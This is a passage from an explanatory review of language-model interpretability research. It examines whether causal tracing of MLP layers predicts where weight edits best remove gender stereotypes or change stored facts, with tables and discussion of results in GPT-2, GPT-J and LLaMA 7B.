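The results in *BiasEdit* go against the simple argument that editing should work best in the layers that tracing identifies. Tracing in GPT-2 medium pointed to the MLPs in layers 0–5 at the gender word, but Xu and colleagues got their best results for this model by editing its last three layers.

The method trains small "editor" networks to compute weight changes that make the stereotyped and anti-stereotyped versions of a sentence equally likely, while keeping the probability of a meaningless version ("Girls tend to be more fish") unchanged. In GPT-2 medium, the share of gender sentences for which the model gave the stereotyped version a higher probability fell from 65.6 to 49.4 percent, where 50 is ideal. The share of comparisons in which it gave a meaningful sentence a higher probability than a meaningless one also fell, from 93.4 to 84.6 percent.

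Xu and colleagues also compared edits of the first three and last three layers, separately and in combination. Editing the lower layers damaged language modelling more, especially in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, so the researchers recommend editing the upper layers. They suggest that the lower layers encode basic patterns of language, so a change there affects all the layers above.

This doesn't show that the trace was wrong, because a site can be important for a stereotype and still be a bad place to edit if the same weights have other functions. If early MLPs supply the general meaning of words, as the traces for race and personas suggest, we would expect changing them to damage language modelling. The damage also depends on the editing method. Cai and colleagues changed layers 3 to 8 of LLaMA 7B with little effect on tests of general ability, probably because their method restricts the change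 to inputs that resemble occupation words.

The upper edits could also easily work without a gender site there. They aim to make "soft" and "determined" equally likely, and weights close to the output can adjust the probabilities of such words directly, whatever the model has computed about "girls". The editor networks also appear to compute each edit from the test sentences. If so, the result shows that the upper layers can balance a given set of word pairs, but it is much weaker evidence of where the model's general association between gender and traits comes from.

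### Facts that are easy to edit where the trace is weak

Hase and colleagues tested the link between tracing and editing more directly than any of the gender studies. They asked whether the trace of an individual fact predicts where that fact is easiest to edit, while the gender studies compare average results for a few ranges of layers.

They used 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly. For each fact, they traced the MLPs with five-layer windows and took the highest effect at any token as each layer's tracing effect. They then used ROME, the single-layer editing method of Meng and colleagues, to replace the fact with a false one, such as that the Autonomous University of Madrid is in Sweden. They did this at nine different layers and scored each edit by how much it raised the probability of the false answer, as a share of the maximum possible increase.

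If tracing were a guide to editing, facts with a strong effect at layer 6 should be easier to edit there. The correlation was slightly negative, at −0.13, and it was close to zero in most other layers. Hase and colleagues then measured how much of the variation in edit success each factor could explain:

| Information used to predict edit success | Variation explained ($R^2$) |
|---|---|
| Tracing effect | 0.016 |
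| Edited layer | 0.947 |
| Both | 0.948 |

Once the edited layer is known, the tracing effect adds almost nothing to the prediction of edit scores. But the 0.947 does not show that one layer is clearly the best. The average score was above 96 percent at every layer except the last, so most of the variation must come from edits failing in the last layer. Scores this close to the maximum also leave little variation for the tracing effect to predict.

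Hase and colleagues repeated the analysis with four editing methods and several goals besides inserting a false fact. These included erasing a fact, which is closer to debiasing, and strengthening a fact the model had already learned. Across these tests, the choice of edited layer explained 58.5 percent of the variation in editing success on average, and the tracing effect never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

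The strongest link appeared in a task designed to resemble causal tracing, which involved adding noise to the subject and editing the model to give the right answer anyway. Even there, the tracing effect added only about 3 points. The paper's main conclusion also held for GPT-2 XL, for a second dataset and for a method that sets activations to zero instead of restoring them.

To explain this, they suggest that an edit in one layer can override information the model has built up in other layers. In their words, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They still see some value in tracing because it helped identify the last subject token as important, and ROME works better on average when it targets that token. But they conclude that if tracing and editing answer different questions, a successful edit is no further evidence for the trace.

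Hase and colleagues tested only facts, edited one at a time. A gender edit changes hundreds of occupations together and has to balance the probabilities of two words instead of raising one, so tracing could be a better guide there. Running their analysis on occupations would test this. For each occupation and layer, the test would measure how much of the pronoun gap restoring the MLP recovers and how much editing it removes. If tracing is informative, occupations with a strong tracing effect at a layer should lose more of their gap when that layer is edited.

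### Two successful edits of LLaMA 7B

Cai and colleagues edited layers 3 to 8 of LLaMA 7B, and Limisiewicz and colleagues edited layers 21 to 29. Both edits removed most of the pronoun association. We can't tell from these results which edit was better, because the two studies used different measures and only Limisiewicz and colleagues tested mainly on new professions. But since both edits worked, a successful edit doesn't show that the edited layers are the only place where the model handles the association.

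If the upper MLPs use gender information that the lower ones supply, we would expect both edits to succeed, because disrupting either step would remove the preference.

The two successes are harder to explain if each site produces the preference independently, because removing one site's contribution should leave the other's in place, as with the backup components that Heimersheim and Nanda describe. However, this assumes that an edit removes only what its own site contributes, and the least-squares edit can do more. It searches for an output at "nurse" that makes the two pronouns equally likely. Suppose, for illustration, that the lower MLPs contribute 0.15 to the preference for "she" and the rest of the model contributes 0.20. The search can find an output for the lower MLPs that contributes −0.20, which cancels the rest of the model's contribution and closes the gap, even though most of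 the gap came from outside those layers.

DAMA is less open to this objection, because it deletes part of an MLP's output and can't put a new signal in its place. Attention can still bring gender information to "because" after the edit, but the model no longer turns it into a clear preference for one pronoun. This suggests that the upper MLPs in LLaMA 7B are necessary for that preference, which a restoration experiment can't show. To be confident, we would need to check that deleting 256 random directions from the same layers has a much smaller effect. We would also need to make the same edit in the lower layers to know whether the effect is specific to the upper ones.

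The upper MLPs could be essential for choosing a pronoun even if the association begins lower down and all their information about nurses comes from there. Measuring the upper MLPs' output after a lower edit would help settle this. In the original model, their output at "because" should differ between "The nurse laughed because" and "The mechanic laughed because". If the difference largely disappeared after the edit in layers 3 to 8, the upper site would depend on the lower one for its information about gender. If the difference remained but the pronoun gap was gone, the lower edit would be counteracting the association elsewhere in the model.
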